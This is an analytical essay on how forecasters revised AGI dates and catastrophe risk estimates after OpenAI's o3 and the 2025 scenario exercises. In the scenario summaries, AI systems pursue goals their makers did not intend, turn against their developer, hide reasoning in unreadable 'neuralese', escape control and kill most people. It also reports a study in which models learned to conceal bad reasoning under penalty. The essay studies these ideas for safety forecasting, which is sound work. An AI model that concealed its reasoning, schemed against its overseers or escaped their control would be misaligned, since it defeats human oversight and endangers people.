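Kidd, who works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published his assessment on 14 January 2025. He wrote it quickly to fill a gap in the programme's curriculum, and called himself far from an expert on its topics. He thought the expected arrival date of AGI was largely unchanged, though perhaps a year closer. He concluded that the new kind of model was "weakly positive for AI safety", provided it had a negligible effect on when AGI arrives.

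That condition prevents double counting because it excludes the effect of an earlier date, so he judges only how dangerous AGI will be when it comes. A reader who disagrees with him about dates can add that effect separately.

Kidd's own "year closer" may call for such a correction. On the rough slopes given earlier, AGI arriving a year sooner adds between 0.7 and 3 percentage points to a lifetime risk estimate, and an effect that is only weakly positive might not cover that. He reached it from five considerations:

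| Consideration | Kidd's view in January 2025 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| High running costs | Less danger from a sudden mass deployment | The first AGI costs about as much to run as o3 |
| Readable reasoning | Oversight becomes easier | Developers don't let models reason in something other than language |
| Theft of models | Less worrying on balance | Most thieves couldn't afford to run what they stole |
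| Studying models' inner workings | Unclear | Whether smaller models are easier or harder to take apart |
| More reinforcement learning | Weakly good | Training rewards the reasoning steps, and people can read them |

Running costs appear twice in this list, which is legitimate because they bear on two separate dangers. Readable reasoning also appears twice, because it lets people monitor a finished model and lets trainers reward sound steps. Both benefits disappear if the written reasoning is unfaithful, so together they should count for less than two independent pieces of good news.

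Kidd used the cost argument, which Ord made at more length in February, to answer a scenario by the writer Holden Karnofsky in which whoever builds the first human-level AI runs several hundred million copies of it. But Kidd also wrote that running costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that pace, even the thousandfold increase he had in mind would be reversed in three years, well before the mid-2031 AGI date he quoted from Metaculus. His argument therefore works only if the first AGI is, like o3, a new model whose running costs have not yet fallen.

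Kokotajlo disputed the last row of the table in a comment. He expected companies to rely heavily on rewarding final answers, and he thought adding rewards for good-looking steps would be worse than rewarding answers alone, because it would make the written reasoning less faithful. Kidd then added a note withdrawing his claim that this training straightforwardly rewards the process. He now thought more reinforcement learning on chains of thought would be bad news for safety. DeepSeek's paper, published later that month, supported Kokotajlo's expectation about final answers, since R1-Zero had received no separate reward for its reasoning.

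The note reverses one of the four favourable items, but Kidd left his overall conclusion unchanged. He hadn't weighted the items, so nobody can calculate whether the conclusion still holds. If, for illustration, each favourable item had lowered the risk by one point, the reversed item would now raise it by one, and the total reduction would fall from four points to two. AGI arriving a year sooner would then offset at least a third of the remaining reduction, and possibly all of it. Kidd's revision was coherent both before and after the note, but the favourable evidence was considerably weaker afterwards.

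A comment by the writer Gwern challenged more of Kidd's argument. Like Ord a few weeks later, Gwern thought that companies could use costly reasoning to train better and cheaper models, and might never release the expensive ones. If that is right, AGI arrives sooner and is cheap to run soon afterwards, so Kidd's condition about dates fails and he can no longer take reassurance from high running costs. A forecaster who believes Gwern should expect AGI earlier and also expect more copies to be running soon after it arrives. This isn't double counting, because the arrival date and the number of copies are separate estimates. Other commenters doubted that this way of training models would work outside mathematics and programming.

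Another commenter under Kidd's post said that the new models had moved their AGI date earlier and that the cost argument did not reassure them. They argued that a leading company could switch its computing power from developing AI to running it, and would still have a large number of very fast AIs. Companies and governments had always been this commenter's main worry, more than terrorists or thieves, so this was a coherent reason to reject Kidd's reassurance. The commenter didn't mention that the earlier date should by itself have raised their estimate of the risk a little.

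### Kokotajlo, asked about both

In March 2025 another user asked Kokotajlo about his P(doom), since he had already reported that his median date for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028. Kokotajlo replied that he hadn't tried to calculate his P(doom) recently and still felt "rather pessimistic for all the usual reasons". He named a new OpenAI paper as a positive update and US Vice President JD Vance's hostility to AI safety as a negative one, and said there had been various others.

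Neither reason concerns dates, so there is no sign that he counted his new date twice. Leaving the number unchanged was not careless either, because by the same slopes a one-year delay would lower the estimate by at most three points, too little to matter to someone who describes his view as "rather pessimistic".

The OpenAI paper, from March 2025, reported that models can learn to conceal bad reasoning when developers penalise it. Kokotajlo had been discussing this possibility since 2023, so the result should hardly have changed his mind. He was more pleased that OpenAI had published it with a strong recommendation not to train models this way. Both of Kokotajlo's updates were therefore about the people in charge of AI, because OpenAI's decision to publish and Vance's stance are evidence of how a company and a government will behave.

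When he called the news good, he already expected the recommendation to come under pressure within a few years, once researchers found that models work better without readable reasoning. Companies would then have to abandon it, fall behind, or coordinate with one another and the government, and he had little faith that they would coordinate.

Nobody can tell whether Kokotajlo's two updates were the right size, because there is no number from before or after them. His AGI dates are far better documented. Eli Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median dates back as far as 2018, and separates their personal forecasts from the outputs of the models they built.

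### From 15% to 95%

On 12 December 2024, eight days before OpenAI announced o3, a LessWrong user published the two probabilities behind his estimate of extinction risk from AI, which most people leave out. He put the chance of artificial superintelligence by 2030 at 15%, meaning AI that beats the best humans at basically everything a person can do on a laptop with internet access. If it came by then, he thought there was a 30% chance that it would kill everyone soon afterwards. The product is 4.5%, which he rounded to 5%.

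A reader replied that o3 had moved their own estimate for 2030 to 95%, with most of the remaining 5% reserved for regulation and unprecedented global cooperation. The reader did not say what the estimate had been before. Had it been the 15% in the post, o3 would have needed a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.15/0.85} \approx 108$$

Since no probability can exceed 100%, results like o3's could then have had at most a 0.9% chance in a world without superintelligence by 2030. The demand is weaker for someone who started higher:

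| Estimate before o3 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 95% | Highest allowable chance of o3's results without superintelligence by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 108 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 21% |

The figure in the first row is very hard to defend, because people could easily describe a world with o3 and no superintelligence. Several did so in the comments on *o3*, a LessWrong post about the announcement. One argued that o3 got its scores through brute force on well-posed problems with easily checked answers, and that this might not carry over to real work. Another thought that models would have to become far more reliable before they could replace many workers. A third pointed out that a quarter of the FrontierMath problems were at the level of undergraduates or school olympiads, so o3's 25% score might have come mostly from those. Someone could disagree with all of this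 and still give it more than a 1% chance of being right. A revision from 80% to 95% would be much easier to justify, but the reader gave neither a starting point nor an argument, so we can't judge whether the revision was coherent.

Someone who accepted the post's 30% and raised their probability of superintelligence by 2030 from 15% to 95% would have to raise their probability of extinction by this route from 4.5% to 28.5%, without having learned anything about alignment. The rise is so large because the estimate counts only superintelligence that arrives by 2030, and nearly all the probability now falls before then. The author had chosen 30% partly because he expected competent people to keep a superintelligence contained, and expected a pause to become politically possible once they had evidence that it was unsafe. A forecaster who expects superintelligence much sooner might well doubt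 that politicians would be ready in time, and could raise the 30% for that reason. But this would count the early arrival twice if the 30% already assumed superintelligence by 2030, as it did here.

### Whether o3 was already in the price

In the comments on *o3*, a user asked how people's AGI dates had changed. A commenter called Thane answered that his had not, because he had made the whole revision in November 2023, when rumours spread about an OpenAI project named Q*. The user objected that a rumour is not a demonstration, and that someone who hears from a friend's cousin that a coin lands heads 80% of the time should still learn something from seeing it land heads. Thane replied that he had been about 95% confident, so there was little left to learn.

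The limit on expected results supports him. A result that someone was 95% sure of can barely raise their estimate, so someone who believes a rumour that strongly can properly do nearly all of their updating before seeing the result.

But "a result like o3's" could describe many results. Another commenter said o3 might be like learning that 80 of 100 coin tosses came up heads, where it matters how many heads one had expected. Thane had expected OpenAI to succeed at well-posed mathematics, which is a less specific prediction than solving a quarter of FrontierMath's problems by December 2024. People who answered AI Digest's survey before o3 had expected only about 11% by the end of 2025.

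Thane also said that only the timing had been uncertain, and an AGI date depends on timing. If he had been 95% sure that the result would come eventually but only 50% sure that it would come by the end of 2024, its arrival in December could in principle have doubled his probability of early AGI. But he reported that the timing was mostly within his expectations too.

Thane's critic wanted a dated forecast on a public site. Thane had only a private message from 1 December 2023, which gave no probabilities and which he himself did not consider impressive. He claimed only that a consistent person could have fully updated their timelines in November 2023, and that is correct. Nobody else can check whether he did so himself, but he wasn't asking anyone to trust his other predictions. He gave no risk estimate.

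The Q* rumours also weaken a common argument for early AGI, that OpenAI had needed only three months to get from o1 to o3. One commenter argued that OpenAI had probably had a working version of o1 for about a year before releasing it, and had announced o3 almost as soon as it existed. The real interval would then be more than a year. Another replied that companies always have their next model in progress, so the time between announcements is still a fair measure. That is true only if the delay before each announcement is about the same, and here it probably was not. People who took the three-month gap as evidence of acceleration, in addition to o3's scores, probably gave o3 too much weight.

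One participant moved their AGI dates earlier because they thought o3 had made it likely that companies would build training systems costing $100–200 billion. They reasoned that AGI would come a few years sooner if it needed systems of that size and companies would otherwise have built only $30 billion ones. This is a sound reason, but a forecaster who uses it should update only slightly when a company announces such a system, because her forecast already assumes one is likely.

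### Alarm, with and without a risk estimate

Much of the alarm in the comments was about jobs. One commenter said a stall in AI progress had been their last hope of avoiding a world where nobody is employable, and another was surprised to find more dread about personal job loss than about human survival. Someone can coherently become much more afraid of unemployment without changing their probability of extinction, so these comments are not evidence of rising P(doom).

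One commenter addressed both dates and alignment. They called the pace of improvement alarming and said they would hate for their short timelines to turn out right. But they also thought that "deliberative alignment", OpenAI's method of teaching models to reason about their safety rules, showed promise for real alignment. They gave no numbers, but they could revise both estimates without counting the same evidence twice, because the scores and the safety method are separate.

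Boaz Barak, who worked on the method, wrote in the same discussion that it improves as models become more capable, and that o1 was already more robust than o1-preview. If he is right, o3's scores are a reason to expect AGI sooner but also a small reason to think alignment is more tractable, and the two effects on risk partly cancel. Another commenter replied that the rules seemed written for answering users' questions and would not be enough for a model that acts on its own in the world. This objection bears on risk estimates because most catastrophe scenarios involve AI that acts on its own.

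### People who still expected a long wait

The most careful revision in the discussion came from a commenter who had written ten logic puzzles about two years earlier to measure progress towards AGI. The commenter believed most smart LessWrong readers could solve them with enough time, kept them private, and planned to "freak out" if language models solved them. The best score was still one out of ten when OpenAI announced o3. DeepSeek's model then solved two, and o3-mini solved three on its high setting.

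DeepSeek's second solution shocked the commenter, whose probability that language models can scale to AGI "increased significantly, although not to 50%". The puzzles tested whether a model can reason through a long sequence of steps, which the commenter had thought language models would be bad at indefinitely. They didn't test two other abilities: sequential reasoning about subjects where nobody can easily check the steps, which AGI would also require, and inventing new concepts, which it probably would. In a February 2025 LessWrong post, Rafael Harth used much the same reasoning to argue that AGI within ten years remained unlikely despite DeepSeek and o3.

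The commenter also explained why a score of five or eight out of ten would not cause another revision of the same size. The idea that sequential reasoning was an insurmountable obstacle could be disproved only once, and they now expected most of the other puzzles to be solved. Few people in these discussions were so explicit about not revising their views twice for the same reason.

Even this commenter may have been slightly inconsistent. They said that a score of ten out of ten within a year would definitely take them above 50%, and that the same score within three years probably would. Suppose their estimate was 40% and they thought a perfect score within three years was 80% likely. A perfect score could then raise their estimate to at most 50%. So either they thought a perfect score was less likely than that, or their estimate should already have been higher. They admitted that they were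 changing their views a lot at the time.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described his forecast at the end of 2024 as having two peaks that had moved further apart. If models like o1 and o3 led to AI that can improve itself in broad ways, he expected that to happen in two to three years. His best guess, which he said he wasn't very confident in, was that they would not and that the excitement was "very overblown". In that case, he expected a slump in AI within about a year and a wait of roughly ten years for another breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer. A reader later asked whether progress might fall in between, with about five years to go. A two-peaked forecast leaves little room for that.

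When a forecast has two peaks, equal changes in the probability of the early peak can move the median by very different amounts. Suppose the early peak in Wentworth's forecast is spread evenly over years 2 to 3 and the late one over years 7 to 13. (The second range is invented, since he said only "about ten years".) If the early peak has a 20% chance, the median is a little over nine years away. Raising that chance to 40% brings the median to eight years, and raising it to 60% brings it to less than three.

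So a person with a forecast like Wentworth's can move their median much earlier and be right to leave their risk estimate almost unchanged. If early AGI is 15 points more dangerous than late AGI, as in the four-way example, each of those steps should raise total risk by three points. Multiplying the five-year drop in the median by 0.7 to 3 points a year would instead give a rise of about 4 to 15 points.

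Wentworth argued that the two worlds differ in danger. In the fast one, he thought, a good outcome would probably depend on handing much of the alignment research to AI, and the main obstacle would be people's poor understanding of how to align something much smarter than themselves. His reasoning has the right structure for a coherent revision, but it can't be checked numerically because he put no probability on either peak or on catastrophe.

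### Experts who rely on one another

A commenter on Kidd's post advised against relying on Metaculus and Manifold for AGI dates and recommended people with a record of thinking about the subject, including Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, who had both recently changed their forecasts. But Cotra had written that she now deferred heavily on these dates to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and at Redwood, an AI safety research group, because they had more hands-on experience with the best systems. A reader who adjusts her own forecast equally for Greenblatt's change and for Cotra's is therefore largely counting Greenblatt's view twice.

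Cotra added her own observation that some of the benchmarks she followed looked likely to reach their ceiling about 1 to 1.5 years after she started following them, rather than the two to three years she would have guessed. She had also heard from friends that AI agents were doing useful tasks that would take a person between a few minutes and an hour. She posted this after the o3 announcement, but it isn't clear how much of her change was due to o3.

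Other forecasters published a date without an earlier estimate to compare it with. Two days after the o3 announcement, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024) gave a median of three years to AGI. Nikola had already run several workshops on how to live and work with such a short timeline, so he may well have held this view before o3. A single median doesn't show whether he changed his forecast, so we can't use it to judge whether any change was coherent.

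### Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

The heads of the three leading companies spoke mostly about when AGI would come. In November 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he could see a path for recent progress to continue for some years. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. This is weaker evidence of a revised timeline than it sounds, because he gave no date. A company that knows how to build something may still need five or fifty years to do it.

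Altman had seen o3 and its successors in development before anyone outside OpenAI, so his confidence might have reflected information missing from the public scores. But he was also raising money. If he had a 90% chance of sounding this confident with AGI near and a 70% chance with AGI far off, his statement would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. That would raise a forecaster's probability that AGI was near from 40% to 46%, or by less if she had already counted o3's scores.

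In February 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI would "possibly" amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this with a 2023 interview in which he said that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even to somebody who talked to it for an hour. That earlier forecast pointed to 2025 or 2026, a year sooner, but it was for a much lower threshold, and he could reasonably have held both forecasts at the same time. The two statements therefore don't show whether o1, o3 or R1 changed his mind.

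Anthropic's forecast was hard to test for the same reason. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but its author had to define "powerful AI" precisely before he could judge the forecast. He put the chance of such AI by early 2027 at around 6%. He also wished Anthropic had predicted what would happen along the way, so that outsiders could check the forecast before the deadline.

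Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appeared to move the furthest. In the autumn of 2024 he had spoken of AGI in about ten years, and in January 2025 he said it was probably three to five years away. Using the middle of that range, his forecast had moved about six years closer in a few months. With no other news, the slopes would imply a rise of roughly 4 to 18 points in his lifetime risk estimate, which is large enough to test. But he gave no risk estimate with either forecast, and Altman and Amodei gave none with the statements above, so nobody can judge whether any of the three revised coherently.

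### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, who had just shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a risk estimate on BBC radio on 27 December 2024. The interviewer asked whether he had changed his view that there was a one-in-ten chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. He answered "Not really" and then said 10% to 20%. News outlets ran headlines saying he had raised his estimate, though the new range includes the old figure.

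Using the middle of his range, 15%, Hinton's estimate rose by five points. To explain the whole increase, his expected AGI date would have to have moved about two to seven years earlier. He said that AI had progressed much faster than he expected and that most experts now thought it would become smarter than people within about twenty years, but he didn't say how far his own date had moved. When the interviewer remarked that the number was going up, he answered that people had never before had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves. That could explain a high estimate, but it was just as true when he said 10%, so it doesn't explain the increase. He spoke a week after the o3 announcement, but in the published accounts of the interview he did not connect his figures to o3 or any other reasoning model.

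Yoshua Bengio explicitly addressed o3 in a note he added to the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chaired. A large group of experts finished writing the report on 5 December 2024 and published it at the end of January 2025. Bengio added the note because o3 had appeared in between. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach, and that the trend could have profound implications for the risks of AI. He also wrote that the same abilities could help defend against misuse and malfunctions, and that there was not yet public information on how o3 handled open-ended work in the real world.

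Bengio gave neither an AGI date nor a probability of catastrophe in the note. He warned readers that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed the risks, which was fair because the assessment predates o3. Readers who had already changed their estimates because of o3's scores had no reason to change them again after reading the note, since Bengio relied on the same results OpenAI had announced in December.

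## Scenario exercises of 2025

A scenario about the arrival of AGI has to link timelines to risk because it needs a date, a technical path and an outcome. It describes one possible future in detail, whereas a forecast spreads probability over many. A reader who finds the scenario convincing may come to expect that AGI will arrive sooner, that its reasoning will be unreadable and that the outcome will be bad, without having seen any new measurements.

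*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known of these stories and is told month by month. Its detail makes it more persuasive but also less likely to come true as written. If a story has five main steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 17%. Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepts this trade-off in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely.

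### What happens in the story

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, and by early 2026 its Agent-1 lets it make algorithmic progress at 1.5 times the normal pace. In January 2027 Agent-2 raises this to three times the normal pace, and in February Chinese spies steal the model.

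Two breakthroughs in March 2027 produce Agent-3. One is "neuralese", in which a model feeds its internal numbers back into its early layers instead of writing out its reasoning in words. The other is a training cycle in which a model reasons at length and then learns to reach the same answers quickly, which Ord had compared to AlphaGo Zero. Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task as well as OpenBrain's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies of it.

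By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4's goals are not the ones OpenBrain intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and could reward honesty only where the trainers could check it. In the worse of the two endings, AI that is much better than people at every cognitive task arrives in December 2027.

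Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. They expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score at the end of that year was 80.9%. For early 2026 they expected 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench, and the scores at the end of 2025 were 82% and 1.13. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, estimates that progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. These results are evidence about how fast AI is improving, but they can't show whether a system like Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

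### Where the date came from

Work on *AI 2027* began in early 2024, before o1 existed, and Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time they published. They considered moving the story back a year, but this would have taken a lot of work and changed few of its implications. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. This is possible because a forecast with a long tail of late dates can peak well before its median.

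The supporting research includes a model of when a superhuman coder will arrive, although it served more as a check on the story's date than as its source. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate the date by two methods. (Nikola Jurkovic is the Nikola who published a three-year median two days after the o3 announcement.)

The first method extends a trend that METR had just reported in models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten working years on METR's kind of task, about 16 doublings away. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough, about ten doublings away. They put the doubling time at 4.5 months. If that stays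 constant, models would reach Lifland's threshold in about six years and Jurkovic's in a little under four.

But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic a 40% chance, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the two thresholds are only about three years and two and a half years away. The full model adds some months for the coder to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts time because AI increasingly helps with the research.

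The second method starts from the date when models will match the best humans on RE-Bench and adds the time needed to close the gaps between that and real work at an AI company. At the 2024 pace of progress, the central guesses for these gaps add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch, a forecasting company that also took part. One gap is learning to work without ready-made tests and other outside feedback, for which Jurkovic allowed three months, Lifland six and FutureSearch 18. This is close to the question that R1 had left open, whether skill at checkable problems carries over to other work.

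The medians for a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges, were as follows in April 2025:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | Not given |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall view | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

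In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about three years before Lifland's own overall median. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at about a year and a half for the writers in general, but thinks the huge coverage of the scenario still shifted the mood. A reader who adopted 2027 in the belief that it was the writers' median therefore ended up with an earlier date than theirs.

The overall forecasts are later than the models' forecasts because they allow for events outside the models. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* attributes its extra year to possible government intervention, geopolitical trouble such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and companies stumbling or having other priorities. Government intervention might also make AGI safer, but a war over Taiwan probably would not.

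### What the reasoning models contributed

The *AI 2027* timeline model doesn't use o3's well-known FrontierMath and ARC-AGI scores as inputs, although people often mention o3 and *AI 2027* together. Its starting values come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is also a reasoning model, and a result for o1 helped Jurkovic estimate the gap for outside feedback. Lifland used o3-mini to do the arithmetic for his own range on that gap, 0.8 to 45 months.

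The reasoning models influenced these scenarios mainly indirectly, through the doubling time. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months. For Jurkovic's ten doublings, using 4.5 months instead of seven brings the threshold about two years closer. 80,000 Hours attributes a large part of the rise in time horizons to newer models thinking for much longer. A forecaster who had already moved her AGI date earlier because of o1 and o3 had therefore already counted part of those two years.

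The story also draws on the three models. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the short interval between o1 and R1 to help judge how far behind China is, though they too think OpenAI had a comparable model some months before it released o1. In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. OpenBrain trains its models with OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which fails to give Agent-4 the intended goals.

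### titotal's criticism and the reply

In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique that called the timeline model bad. One of its main targets was the faster curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then even an endless series of doublings takes only

$$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

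The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028, whether models started at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had had a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, models would reach Lifland's threshold less than one month earlier on this curve, compared with 4.5 months earlier on the constant one. It is strange that, on this curve, the ability of a new model like o3 should hardly change a forecaster's AGI date.

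titotal also objected that the model fitted past data badly, that many other curves fit the same few points and lead to very different dates, and that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little behind it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed about the many curves, and blamed the poor fit largely on a programming error that overstated how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder arrived. In their example, AI should have multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by about 1.9 at the halfway point, but the code multiplied it by about 3.1. Fixing the error moved the median nine months later. The fix and other changes, mostly suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved Lifland's median on the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by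 the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

They defended the faster curve and said they should have given it more weight than 45%. They argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, so the doublings must speed up at some point for AI to reach that level. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% per doubling is about right.

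On life decisions, they answered that everyone has to act on some belief about AGI dates, and that intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That justifies building the model, but not treating its output as an observation. A reader who had adopted August 2027 as her median and raised her risk estimate accordingly should have lowered that estimate once the correction appeared. On the rough slopes given earlier, a delay of two and a quarter years lowers it by about two to seven percentage points.

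### Two endings from one date

The story splits in October 2027, after a leaked memo reveals evidence that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and by 2030 the AIs have killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee brings in outside experts, who confirm the problem. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds new models that reason in readable English. Humanity survives, but a very small group of people ends up with enormous power.

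Both endings have the same date, so the date can't decide between them. The same events would be nearly as frightening if they were set in 2037. An early arrival does make the bad ending more likely in some ways, since OpenBrain has only months to study each model and the government hardly understands the models. But the rest of the danger comes from separate assumptions that training produces goals the developers did not intend, a close rival makes delay look dangerous, and officials choose badly.

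The assumption about readable reasoning matters most to anyone who took comfort from o1's chain of thought. A token of text carries about 17 bits of information, and *AI 2027* estimates that neuralese could pass on more than a thousand times as much. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published, they knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models, because it makes training less efficient. They expected its benefits to outweigh this drawback by April 2027. They also thought that training the written reasoning to look nice could have a similar effect. If the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, they wrote, developers will notice bad goals much more easily and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". A 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, a related technique, makes the assumption seem more plausible.

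Neuralese is also a legitimate reason to link AGI's arrival date to its danger, because in the scenario it both speeds up progress and makes the models harder to oversee. Someone who thinks AGI can come by 2027 only with neuralese should therefore consider an early AGI more dangerous. Others can accept the same date with much less worry if they think longer written reasoning would be enough.

### A story chosen for being bad

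Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. It too follows an invented company. The company's model learns to do computer work through reinforcement learning, takes over much of the company's research and escapes its control, and most of humanity dies.

Clymer chose the story from among the worst futures he found plausible. He told readers that it was not a prediction and that he didn't expect AI to progress so fast or be so hard to control, so its two-year timeline is not his median. The story can show readers how a disaster might unfold, including steps they hadn't considered, but it gives no information about how likely such a disaster is.

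The short schedule leaves nobody time to test the model properly or organise a response. Clymer separately assumes that training gives the model aims of its own, that the company fails to stop it, and that the model can then defeat everybody else. Someone who already expected AGI within two years because of o3 still needs reasons to believe each of these assumptions.

### AI as a normal technology

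Less than two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. It is more an argument than a story, but it also offers beliefs that fit together, in this case slow change and a low risk of catastrophe. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can go. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

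Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that high benchmark scores show an AI can do a job. A model can pass the bar exam without being able to do much of what lawyers do. They expect people to keep control of AI through fairly ordinary means, such as monitoring, limits on access and cybersecurity, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They give neither an AGI date nor a probability of catastrophe.

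Slow adoption lowers the risk in some ways, because early failures are more likely to be small and governments have time to learn from them. But the essay's optimistic conclusion also depends on the claim that companies will not hand much power to systems that haven't proved reliable, because markets and regulators would punish companies that did. That claim could be false even if adoption takes decades, and companies might still lose control of AI late in the process.

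*AI 2027* could be right about the danger even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself for AI research and releases only a weaker version of Agent-3 to the public, in July 2027. Hospitals and banks that take years to adopt AI would not slow this research. Whether AI research can speed up so much inside one company matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that progress depends on experience with real use, which would also hold the company back. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist, especially in computing power for experiments, but their scenario still has Agent-3 quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress.

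### Reading a scenario after o3

Suppose the forecaster from the four-way example reads *AI 2027* in April 2025. She has already raised her probability of early AGI from 40% to 60% because of o3. She puts the risk at 35% if AGI comes early and 20% if it comes late, so her total risk estimate is now 29%.

The publication of AI 2027 should hardly change a forecaster's estimates. The choice of 2027 predates o1's release, and a similar scenario would probably have been written whether or not AGI was near. Kokotajlo's opinion does deserve some weight, because he foresaw chain-of-thought reasoning and the use of more computation for answers in a 2021 scenario. But a forecaster who had already taken his short timeline into account shouldn't count it again just because it now appears in a story.

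METR's trend is new to her, though it overlaps with what she learned from o3. Suppose that, given what she already knew, she thinks the trend is 1.3 times as likely if AGI comes early as if it comes late. Her probability of early AGI then rises from 60% to 66%, and her estimate of total risk rises by about one percentage point, to 29.9%.

The argument about neuralese may also be new to her. Suppose her 35% risk given early AGI was the average of two cases she considered equally likely, 45% if the first such systems reason unreadably and 25% if they reason in plain language. If the story persuades her that unreadable reasoning is 70% likely, her risk given early AGI rises to 39%, and her total to 32.6%. Together, the two things she learned from *AI 2027* raise her total by less than four points.

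If the story also reminds her how impressive o3 was, and she applies December's likelihood ratio of 2.25 a second time, her probability of early AGI rises to 81% and her total risk to 35.5%. The last three points of that total risk come from counting o3 twice. She could easily miss this mistake, because the story would feel like a new reason to expect AGI soon.

If she then reads Narayanan and Kapoor and decides that benchmark scores say less about real work than she had thought, she should revise the weight she gave to o3. She might now judge o3's results to be 1.5 times as probable if AGI is early as if it is not, down from 2.25 times. Before she accounts for *AI 2027*, that puts early AGI at 50% and her total risk at 27.5%. The argument about benchmarks gives her no reason to change her conditional risk estimates of 35% and 20%, unless she also accepts what Narayanan and Kapoor say about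 control.

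## July 2025 to late 2026: dates move later, then partly back

Between early 2025 and January 2026, forecasters moved their AGI dates later again, which provides a second test of whether people revise their estimates coherently. Someone who raised her risk estimate because AGI looked nearer should lower it by about the same amount when AGI looks further off, unless she has learned something else about the danger. The forecaster from the four-way example raised her probability of early AGI from 40% to 60% after o3, and her total risk from 26% to 29%. If disappointing news in the autumn of 2025 lowers her probability of early AGI to 40% again, her total risk should return to 26%.

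A person can fail this test by leaving her risk estimate unchanged when AGI looks further off. If she adds three percentage points each time AGI looks nearer and never subtracts any, three such swings will take her from 26% to 35%, even though her AGI dates end up where they began.

### Metaculus dates from February 2025 to October 2026

Old copies of the two Metaculus questions give these medians:

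| Copy from | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Not found | 4 April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Not found |
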